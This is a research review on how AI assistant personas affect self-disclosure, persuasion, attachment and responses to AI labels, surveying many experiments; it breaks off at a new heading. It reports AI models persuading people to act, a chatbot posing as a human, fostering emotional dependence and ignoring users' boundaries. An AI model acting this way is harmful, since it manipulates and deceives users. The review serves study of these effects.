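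A human appearance may still make people less willing to disclose something shameful. In a short review, *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, Cox (2025) describes research by Pickard and colleagues in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an animated agent or a human interviewer. Cox also cites evidence that people who believe in the machine heuristic disclose more. Cox acknowledges that findings on social presence conflict, but suggests fear of judgement as a common factor.

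Fear of judgement can cancel out the advantages of a human listener. In *Digital confessions*, an experiment with 286 people, participants feared judgement less from a chatbot but trusted a human more. They reported being equally intimate in their disclosures to both. Only the feeling of being anonymous directly affected how intimate the disclosures were.

People also differ in how much they fear judgement from others. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people chose whether to share an emotional experience with an AI or a human. The 1,279 who chose the AI considered it much less judgemental than a person (d = 1.17). The 615 who chose a human saw no such difference, and expected far more emotional support from a human. An experiment that assigns partners at random averages over both groups.

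Users who feel safe confiding in a machine may be considering only whether other people will find out. In interviews for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026), users of companion apps said their secrets were safer with a bot because it couldn't tell their friends. The company behind the app can still store the conversation, and when people do think about the company, they may no longer feel safer with a machine. Across nine experiments with 2,887 people, Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli found that consumers trusted a brand less after giving information to its AI than after giving it to a human. The explanations they studied include the size of the audience and a sense of exploitation.

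### When each effect should win

A simple model fits most of these results. Suppose a human cue makes people more willing to answer by an amount r, because of rapport, and less willing by j × s, because of fear of judgement. Here s is how shameful the answer is, from 0 to 1, and j is how strongly the cue makes users feel that someone might judge them. The cue increases disclosure when

r > j × s, or s < r / j.

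If r is 2 and j is 5, a human name or face helps with questions that score below 0.4, such as those about jobs and hobbies, and hurts with questions that score above 0.4, such as those about drug use or debt.

The model also suggests that people will disclose the most on any topic when they feel rapport without fear. An assistant can create these conditions by being warm and attentive while making it clear that no person is listening. The interviewer in the mental health experiment did both when participants believed she was automated. Zhan and colleagues' empathic chatbot came close, since its users knew they were talking to an AI and it promised them confidentiality. If the model is right, reminding users that an assistant is a machine could make them reveal more about shameful topics.

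## How much persona counts beside the content of the message

People can confide in an assistant without being persuaded by it. When an assistant argues for something, its facts and reasons may matter more than its persona, but most experiments on names, pictures and tone were too small to compare the two. Researchers have run much larger studies of political persuasion by AI. They seldom varied the persona, but their results show how much difference content makes, so persona effects can be compared with it.

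### AI against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a partner, and rated their agreement again. The partner was either a paid human or a leading AI model instructed to rely on facts and evidence. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

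| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Best lay people from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

All the humans except the random lay people competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, none of the 275 individual lay people and debaters had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

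The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. They also didn't ask them to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. Participants rated how human-like their partner seemed from the writing alone. The canvassers couldn't use their faces and voices, which may help them on a doorstep. The results therefore show that AI can out-argue people in a text chat, but they don't measure the value of a human presence.

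An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (g = 0.02, 95% CI −0.05 to 0.09). Results varied between studies by more than chance would explain. The review's search ended in May 2025, and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, several of them from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. A model has little room in a couple of hundred words to supply more facts than a person would, so the findings of the review and the newer trials may both be correct.

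### More human-like but less persuasive

One experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* made the AI's replies shorter and slower. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The constrained version's replies averaged 55 words and took about 92 seconds, much like a debater's. Participants rated this version 7.5 points more human-like, yet it shifted opinions 4.2 percentage points less, which left it level with the coached debaters. If seeming human were the main source of influence in text, the constrained version should have been more persuasive.

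The researchers attribute the loss to the constrained AI giving less information. They counted fact-checkable claims, such as the yearly cost of a policy. The normal AI made about 37 per conversation and the constrained one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, this number, known as claim density, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The pattern was just as strong among the human groups alone.

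Accuracy seemed to matter little. The number of accurate claims alone predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75), and participants were hardly more likely to feel that a partner had lied when more of its claims were false (r = 0.05).

Claim density may not be the whole explanation, because the 13 groups differed in other ways. The number of claims was more strongly linked to persuasion than the number of words when the researchers analysed both together, but they did not randomly assign the number of claims while holding everything else constant.

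The slowed-down AI is also an imperfect test of human-likeness. The constraint changed length, speed and the number of claims together, and participants felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less. If h is the effect of seeming more human and c is the effect of all the other changes, the experiment shows only that

h + c = −4.2 pp.

Human-likeness could have added 2 percentage points (pp) while the other changes subtracted 6.2. In a further analysis that accounted for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders differed by around 1 pp, with a 95% confidence interval extending to about 3 pp. This suggests that whatever human writers add apart from claims is probably no larger than roughly 3 pp. But the experiment did not vary names, voices or backstories, any of which might have more effect than a human-sounding style in an anonymous chat.

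### Prompts, training and personalisation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had already found claim density to be important in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). They tested 19 models on 707 political issues, with 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK. The consent form said participants might talk to an AI, so most presumably knew they were talking to one.

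Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Post-training, the training a model receives after learning from its main body of text, increased persuasion by as much as 51%. In one method, the model generated at least a dozen possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. This added 2.3 points for open models and about 0.6 points for commercial ones. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart in how much they shifted opinions.

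Personalisation added just 0.4 percentage points. The models received each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, gender and political views. This suggests that a company would gain little by fitting arguments to the user, but it doesn't test similarity attraction, because the models didn't claim to resemble the participants.

Two of the prompts used methods that also suit a persona. With the storytelling prompt, the model shared personal experiences, and with the "deep canvassing" prompt, it drew out the user's views before arguing. Both persuaded less than the information prompt, and deep canvassing did worse than the simple instruction. The researchers caution that such methods may work better for humans, for example if people see AI as less empathic. But human persuaders in the 2026 trial who said they relied mainly on stories, shared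 values or listening were no more persuasive than those who said they relied on facts.

In the *Science* study, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 pp more persuasion. At that rate, making 25 fewer claims would have reduced the slowed-down AI's persuasion by 7.5 pp, but it fell by only 4.2 pp. Human-likeness might have made up the difference. A simpler explanation is that each further claim adds less than the one before, which fits the logarithmic scale the 2026 researchers used for their data.

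Messages with more information also contained more errors. For the newer version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78% under the other prompts. But the errors did not seem to persuade people. Telling one model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

Adding factual claims does not reliably make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same kind of information prompt in two experiments with 19,145 people and found no overall benefit. The prompt made Claude models more persuasive and OpenAI's less so. GPT-5 raised support for its side by 20.4 percentage points with a plain prompt but by only 11.0 with the information prompt. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but those with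 more calls to action, such as signing a petition, were much more persuasive. The causation in that last result could be reversed, because a model may suggest action once the user already agrees. The experiments also covered only two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants.

### Removing the facts or changing the speaker

A more direct way to compare content with presentation is to change one at a time. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) did this in conversations where an AI argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. The standard version of the AI reduced belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. A version told to persuade without evidence or reasoning reduced it by only 3.8 points, although it used far more stories and metaphors and appealed more to empathy.

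No other change clearly weakened the effect, whether the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, or halved the length of its replies. In a second experiment, a single tailored message, which gave the AI no chance to build rapport, had about 79% of the effect of a conversation. This roughly matches the *Science* study, where a single message was about two thirds as persuasive as a conversation.

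The first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so it could have missed a 3-point effect of friendly framing. Chen and colleagues also object that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation in general, which would make facts seem more important than they are.

Costello and colleagues combined data from three experiments with 2,594 people and found that the conversation reduced belief by a further 2.1 points for each extra point of general trust in AI on a seven-point scale. If the link were causal, a persona that raised trust by half a point would reduce belief by about one more point. None of the cues in the experiment with David came close to raising trust by half a point.

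Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing persona in this kind of conversation, in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They introduced the same model to 955 people as either an AI or an "expert", and gave it either a neutral or a human-like tone. Neither the role nor the tone made a significant difference. The conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 10 points and in other poorly supported claims by 5.

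An effect of 2 points from role or tone is quite possible, but one above roughly 4 points is unlikely. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.4 points for the difference between the two kinds of belief. The comparisons of role and tone split the same people into two similar halves, so they should be about as precise. Their p-values were above .25, which puts their estimates within about 1.4 points of zero. Adding the 2.4-point margin gives the figure of roughly 4 points.

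In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) did find that a chatbot arguing against COVID-19 conspiracy theories reduced belief by 5.9 points more when they introduced it as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker than when they introduced it as an AI. They suggest that people care more about the source when the topic is their health, or that attitudes to AI have become more negative.

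However, the analysis left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. The published statistics imply that about 180 remained in that group, with an average reduction of 12.9 points. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, the average for the whole group would be

(180 × 12.9 + 87 × 0) / 267 ≈ 8.7 points,

only 1.6 more than in the group that knew it was talking to an AI. The true effect of the human role probably lies somewhere between 1.6 and 5.9 points. It also required people to believe a lie about who was speaking.

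Information about the speaker can also reduce persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers led some people to suspect the model of political bias, and those people were less likely to find it persuasive (d = −0.31). Unlike a name or a photograph, a suspicion of bias gives people a reason to discount the model's claims.

### The sizes side by side

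The table puts these effects on a common scale of 0 to 100. The studies used different topics and models, so only large differences between the rows are meaningful.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI avoids facts and reasoning | −7.2 (adjusted) | Costello and colleagues |
| AI writes at human length and speed | −4.2 | *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* |
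| Different post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Personalised arguments | +0.4 | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| "Expert" role or human-like tone | None detected; more than about 4 unlikely | Boissin and colleagues |
| Human role in a conversation about health | +5.9, or about +1.6 if doubters did not change their minds | Ballot and colleagues |

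Content seems to affect opinions more than persona does, but how much more is uncertain. The two experiments that varied who the speaker seemed to be were too small to reliably detect a persona effect of 2 points, which would be about as large as the benefit of the information prompt.

### Requests, repeated contact and attachment

The balance between persona and content may be different when an assistant tries to get people to act. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in the UK. An AI tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, which meant going to another website and entering their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a conversation about the petition increased signing by 19.7 percentage points compared with a conversation about a neutral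 topic.

The information prompt was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. Asking for small commitments before larger ones raised signing by 20.6 points, and a prompt that combined all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but it increased signing mainly among existing supporters, who need encouragement to act more than they need information.

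Hackenburg and colleagues also report no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing (r = 0.18). But with only eight strategies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The fact that the information prompt did poorly is better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things.

All eight strategies worked fairly well, so something they had in common may explain much of the effect. One possibility is that people find it awkward to refuse a conversation partner. A persona could increase that awkwardness, as the human cues seemed to do when the bank's chatbot asked for a favour. None of the eight strategies involved a persona, so the petition experiments can't show whether a persona has this effect.

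AI can clearly influence people's actions, including real donations as well as signatures. In the final experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised about 15p more per person than professional canvassers did (14.7 percentage points of the bonus). It was instructed to explain what a donation achieves, but participants also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so its manner may have contributed as well as its facts.

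These effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' influence had fallen from 7.3 points to almost nothing. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation with a stranger therefore has little lasting effect, but people who use an assistant every day may have hundreds of conversations with it.

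A persona could matter here even if it makes no single argument more convincing. Participants in these trials were paid to talk, whereas real users can leave whenever they like. If the effects of separate conversations add up, an assistant's total influence is roughly

number of conversations × effect of each.

A persona that brought people back 20% more often would then increase total influence by 20%, close to the 27% that the information prompt added per conversation. The best evidence so far that a persona keeps people talking is modest. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that people sent more messages to the most humanlike chatbot in the study, but only within a single session.

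Political arguments are also an unusual use of an assistant. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated everyday conversations and found appeals to logic in 69% of the AI's replies, compared with 23% of popular human replies to similar questions on Reddit. Encouragement appeared in 20% of the AI's replies overall, but in 53% of its replies about mental health. The study didn't measure whether the replies persuaded anyone. Someone who seeks comfort from the same character every evening has a relationship with it, which participants in the political trials had no time to form, and may do what it asks for the sake of that relationship.

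## Experiments on AI labels, reminders and training

Users might resist a persona's influence better if they know and remember that they are dealing with a machine. Developers can tell them with an AI label or reminders during the conversation, both of which some laws now require. Training can also prepare people by showing them how AI systems persuade.

### A sales call and a policy argument

In a field experiment on telephone sales, a label removed most of a chatbot's influence. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a call from a human worker or from a chatbot that followed a highly structured script. The calls were about renewing a loan, according to New Neuromarketing's *Are chatbots catching up to human salesmen*. Some customers learned at the start that the caller was a machine, while others learned it after the conversation,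 after their decision or not at all.

The unannounced chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by 79.7%. So for every 100 sales the unannounced chatbot made, the announced one made about 20 and inexperienced workers made about 25.

A later experiment on written arguments found no such effect. In 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026). The wording was the same for everyone who read about a given policy, but one group was told that the message came from an expert AI model, another that it came from a human policy expert, and a third was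 told nothing about its source.

| | Sales calls | Policy messages |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Telephone conversation | One written message |
| Outcome | Purchase | Change in support for the policy, from 0 to 100 |
| Result without regard to labels | As many sales as proficient workers, if unannounced | Support rose by 9.74 points on average |
| Effect of an AI label, compared with no label | 79.7% fewer purchases | 0.11 points more persuasion (95% CI −1.73 to 1.96) |

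A loss proportional to the one in the sales calls would have been 79.7% of the 9.74-point average effect, or about 7.8 points. Based on the confidence interval, a loss of more than about 1.7 points, or 18% of the average effect, is unlikely.

Participants noticed the label, and 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it. But only 39% of those without a label thought a human had written the message, so the label had few false beliefs to correct. Comparing the AI label with the human label avoids this problem. In that comparison, the AI label reduced persuasion by 1.04 points, which could be due to chance. The gap between the two labels was larger among older participants, at about 3 points.

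### Why the results differ

Speech alone doesn't explain the 79.7% loss in the sales calls, even if people mind a machine more when it speaks. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, tested the same kind of label in automated calls to 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Announcing the chatbot at the start made drivers only about 11% less likely to respond. *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* found no evidence that announcing the AI affected trust in investment games with cloned voices.

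In the sales experiment, later announcements did less damage, partly because an announcement made after the decision can't change it. But timing doesn't explain the gap between the two experiments' results, because readers of the policy messages also learned the source before they gave their opinion.

Unlike survey participants, who get paid for finishing, customers can hang up. Calls were much shorter when the chatbot was disclosed, but further analyses in *Frontiers* indicate that hang-ups don't account for the lost sales. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

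Distaste for bots may also have faded since 2019. In the sales experiment, customers with more experience of AI reacted less to the announcement, but in the experiment on policy messages, prior experience with AI tools made no detectable difference to the effect of labels. The two experiments differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show what has changed over time. The 79.7% figure is also a poor guide to how customers would react to a current assistant.

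A more convincing explanation is that the two groups were judging different things. A customer who renews a loan by telephone depends partly on the caller's competence and goodwill, and the label changed opinions of both. A reader can judge a policy argument by its content. Gallegos and colleagues used evidence-based messages and suggest that such messages persuade regardless of the author. In line with this, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an AI label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, but strong arguments partly offset this effect.

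The label "expert AI model" is also flattering, and a plainer one might have made the messages less influential.

### Assistants that identify themselves as AI

An assistant can also mention in its own replies that it is an AI. Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026), in *COMPANIONSIM*, studied this by having a language model write both sides of 2,240 short conversations. In most of these, the prompt told the chatbot to behave in a particular way, such as expressing emotions, claiming a relationship with the user or making clear that it was an AI. A neutral version had no such instruction. In the first of two studies, 628 Americans rated the chatbots without knowing that the conversations were simulated.

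Raters liked the neutral chatbots more than the ones that identified themselves as AI, and had more cognitive trust in the neutral ones. But they also had less cognitive trust in chatbots that called the user "my darling" or claimed to have a sister. Perhaps they preferred a chatbot that answered the question without talking about itself.

The analysis left out the 320 conversations in which users asked about the AI, where such a statement would be most natural. In the rest, it may have seemed like an irrelevant interruption. The raters were also reading someone else's conversation and didn't need advice or company, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a person would react after talking to the same character every evening for months.

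### Reminders in companion apps

An opinion article in Undark (2025) argues that chatbots in emotionally sensitive conversations should frequently remind users that they are talking to an AI with clear limits, because a single notice is not enough. It also recommends that chatbots direct users who show signs of despair or psychosis to human support.

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleague Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding people a chatbot isn't human may do little for those who knowingly seek one out, and could worsen the distress of those who are already isolated. Their opinion paper is summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. The added distress is plausible, since being told their companion isn't human may also remind lonely users that they have no one else to talk to.

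They also warn that reminders could lead people to reveal more, as WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, reports. Conversations with a chatbot lack the legal protection of those with a doctor or lawyer. The interviews with the animated woman support part of this argument, because people who believed she was automated were less afraid of judgement. But they learned this only once, before the interview, so the experiment didn't test repeated reminders.

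Neither side of this dispute has much direct evidence. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best, according to Michigan State University (2026). Such research would need to separate the effect of a reminder's content from the effect of the interruption. For example, a companion app could show some users "I am an AI" every hour and others "You have been chatting for an hour". If both messages shortened conversations equally, the benefit would come from the interruption.

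Reminding users of an assistant's limits may be more useful than reminding them that it is an AI. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, cite research by Bo and colleagues in which persistent disclaimers tended to improve appropriate reliance on a language model. A warning that an answer may be wrong gives users a reason to check it, even if they already know it came from an AI.

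### Training people before they meet a persuasive AI

Training can go further than a label by explaining how a language model becomes persuasive. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next piece of a text, imitate sample answers and choose the better of two replies, and receive a score for how well they are doing. Some exercises cover persuasion, including emotional appeals and personalisation. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

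The 274 participants, all living in the United States, then talked to one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no specific cause, and one helped participants book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "Featured". Participants knew they would not lose real money. The table shows how many agreed to pay or chose a promoted hotel.

| Scenario | After the video | After LLMimic | Difference |
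|---|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 75.9% | 69.2% | −6.7 pp |
| Money without a cause | 32.4% | 26.2% | −6.2 pp |
| Promoted hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% | −15.3 pp |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% | −11.2 pp |

The combined difference is slightly too large because more trained participants happened to get the request for money without a cause, which most people refused. With the same mix of scenarios in both groups, it would be about 9.4 percentage points. After adjustment for the scenario and participants' backgrounds, the odds of success were 42% lower with training. The evidence is borderline, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99, where 1 means no effect. The effect was not significant in any of the three scenarios alone.

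Training reduced agreement to the harmless charity request by about as much as agreement to the harmful request for money. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may make people more resistant to persuasion in general, including beneficial persuasion. But each of these groups had only 34 to 54 people, so the experiment could have missed a large difference in the effect of training between the two scenarios.

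The amounts promised are more consistent with discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, trained participants promised more to the charity than untrained participants did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the agent without a cause ($43.18 against $60.82). If refusals count as zero, the trained group's average promise was still higher for the charity (about $50 against $47) and lower for the agent without a cause (about $11 against $20). But only 11 people in each group agreed to pay the agent without a cause, and chance could easily explain the differences in what they promised.

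It is also unclear why the training worked, if it did. Participants rated their own understanding of AI more highly afterwards, but these ratings did not predict who resisted. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the tutorial and the video. The lessons on persuasion may have mattered more than playing a language model. A control group that received only those lessons could test this. Fan and colleagues did not vary the agents' personas, so their results can't show whether training weakens the effect of a name or a friendly tone.

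### False beliefs and social habits

Labels work best when they correct a belief that matters to the decision. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. An AI-generated picture of an event is poor evidence that the event happened, so the label gives viewers a reason for doubt. By contrast, an argument for importing cheaper medicines may be just as sound whether a person or a program wrote it.

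AI labels don't always help people judge what is true. The Debrief reports a study in which AI labels made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible.

A label should also weaken a persona that depends on deception. In the experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories, an honest label would have removed any advantage the chatbot gained by posing as a journalist or a trainee social worker. A label would also remove the advantage a fraudster gains by using a cloned voice to pose as a relative, but fraudsters have no reason to label the voice.

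Social habits are harder to correct because they can persist when people know the truth. Xu and colleagues tested this by adding interjections and filler words to some versions of their chatbot. These made drivers over 5.6% more likely to respond and 10.1% more likely to show an intention to accept an order. Both increases remained when the chatbot announced that it was a machine. Some drivers may have missed or forgotten the announcement, but the result suggests that a label doesn't remove the effect of a humanlike manner.

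The filler words probably did not make up for the whole cost of the label. If the two effects on responses are relative changes that multiply, a chatbot with both would get

0.89 × 1.056 ≈ 0.94

times as many responses as one with neither. A company that has to label its chatbot could therefore recover about half of the lost responses by making it sound more human.

The way an assistant explains itself can also influence people who know it is an AI. In a study by Marusich and colleagues, 320 people used AI predictions to make judgments such as whether a student would pass a course. They followed both correct and incorrect predictions more often when these came with a written explanation, and their decisions did not become meaningfully more accurate.

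Most users of assistants such as ChatGPT already know they are talking to an AI. A label can prevent users from mistaking "David" for a human financial adviser, but it gives no new information to those who know David is a program and still find it awkward to refuse.

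## Surveys, long trials and reported cases from products in use

Most of the experiments so far lasted a single session. Someone who talks to the same assistant every day might tire of its persona or grow attached to it. The best evidence on longer use comes from two 2025 trials that randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot and followed them for four weeks. Audits, surveys and news reports come closer to how people use real products, but they are weaker evidence about causes.

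### A month of typing or talking

In a 2025 study by MIT and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. The system prompt made the neutral voice professional and the engaging voice more expressive and responsive. Participants rated their loneliness from 1 to 4 and their emotional dependence on the chatbot from 1 to 5. The table compares each voice with text among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time.

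| Difference from text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 |

On these figures, a more human way of communicating left people slightly less lonely and less dependent. But the figures are adjusted for time spent, and the voices affected how long people stayed. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. At six minutes a day, the adjustment compares unusually keen text users with average users of the engaging voice, which loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

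The adjustment could even reverse the result. Longer use went with more dependence, with a coefficient of 0.10. If that means 0.10 points per daily minute, and if the link is causal, the total effect of the engaging voice on dependence would be

−0.11 + 0.10 × (6.16 − 4.35) ≈ +0.07 points.

The link may not be causal, since people who become dependent on a chatbot will also use it more. The same goes for the finding that heavier users were lonelier and saw less of other people. Fang and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, so they can't tell whether ChatGPT caused the small average fall in loneliness over the month. They mention holidays and the change of season as other possible causes.

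The three versions differed in how they responded to users as well as in sound, so the trial compares three personas. The text version, which was the ordinary ChatGPT, was in some ways the warmest. It responded empathetically in 47% of its messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. The engaging voice ignored users' boundaries in 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for the text version, perhaps because a spoken system can cut people off.

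This may also explain why people revealed more about themselves in text than in speech. The text chatbot talked more about itself, which could have prompted them to do the same. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is also more private, especially in public places. Valli's interviewees said more by voice than in text, but they gave only one interview, whereas Fang's participants had to find somewhere to talk to ChatGPT every day. Participants shared more facts and thoughts with the engaging voice than with the other one, but no more feelings.

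The trial randomly assigned voice users either Ember, which sounds male, or Sol, which sounds female. Those whose voice was of the opposite gender to their own ended the month lonelier (by 0.17 points) and more dependent (by 0.16). Random assignment gives this comparison a better basis than most of the trial's findings about individual users. The difference in loneliness is surprisingly large, about four to six times the differences between text and the two voices. But Fang and colleagues found it while exploring many traits, including age, attachment style and earlier chatbot use, and such searches tend to turn up some large differences by chance. If it is real, it counts against similarity attraction, which predicts more attachment to a voice like one's own. Romantic interest might explain it, but nobody has tested that.

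### A month with a model that seeks a relationship

Fang and colleagues changed the persona with prompts, which can have unpredictable effects. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled it more precisely. The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents a trait inside a language model. As the model processes text, it produces internal values h. The researchers added a multiple of the vector v to them:

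h′ = h + λv.

With λ = 0, the model behaved as usual. Raising λ towards 1 made it joke, express emotions, claim to have had experiences, confide in users and show an interest in them. Lowering λ towards −1 made it cold and formal. Users could not easily talk the model out of its assigned manner, as they sometimes can when a prompt sets it.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five values of λ. Participants then had a five-to-ten-minute text conversation every weekday for four weeks, either about personal and emotional matters or about politics. The table compares people who used relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with those who used relationship-avoiding versions (λ below 0), on scales from 0 to 100.

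| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking, in points |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI more as a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Finding it engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Reliance (wanting to discuss problems with it, using its advice) | +2.7 |
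| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.2 |

The persona mainly changed how people saw the AI and felt about it. Its effects on reliance and comfort with disclosure, both self-reported, were much smaller and only just statistically significant (p = .042 and .040). In the single-session experiments, too, cues affected perceived human-likeness more than trust or decisions. The topic of conversation affected reliance and disclosure more than the persona did. Talking about emotional matters instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points and comfort with disclosure by 6.7.

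Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked around λ = 0.5, and people liked the most relationship-seeking version less. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to about λ = 0.3, fairly close to the peak. Testing only the two extremes would underestimate the effects of a moderately warm persona.

Part of the appeal was novelty. People found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, because they tired of the relationship-seeking versions and warmed to the others. Companies that choose a persona based on users' first impressions will therefore overestimate how much people will like it later.

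Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, even as people felt less understood. Kirk and colleagues see early signs of dependence in this. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and calculated that relationship-seeking versions produced one additional such person for every 23 users. The evidence for the second figure is fairly weak because it comes from a one-sided test (p = .025), which counts only evidence in the expected direction. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, so someone who was a little bored but sorry to finish the study would be counted in this group.

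After using an AI for a month, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it, and 44% did. The rate did not differ reliably between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions overall, although it was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking model. These participants were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people in a separate study who had used the AI once. This suggests attachment as well as politeness, but people weren't randomly assigned to the two studies.

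None of this noticeably improved or harmed mental health. People felt slightly better (by 2.5 points) straight after talking to a relationship-seeking version, but after a month their emotional health was the same as in people who had used a relationship-avoiding one. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so even a small average effect is unlikely. A few vulnerable people could still have been seriously harmed without noticeably changing the average.

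The persona also gave people the impression that the AI remembered earlier conversations, even when it couldn't. The researchers gave only some versions access to the user's earlier conversations, which made little difference to most outcomes. But among people whose AI had no such access, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points more personalised than the others did.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues changed humour, emotion and self-disclosure together, so it can't show which of them caused the attachment. It didn't vary names, pictures or voices. It changed what the AI claimed about itself and its feelings for the user, and those claims may be what creates attachment. That could explain why its results seem to contradict those of Fang and colleagues, who mostly changed how expressive the AI was and found that a more engaging voice did not clearly increase dependence.

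### Trying to say goodbye

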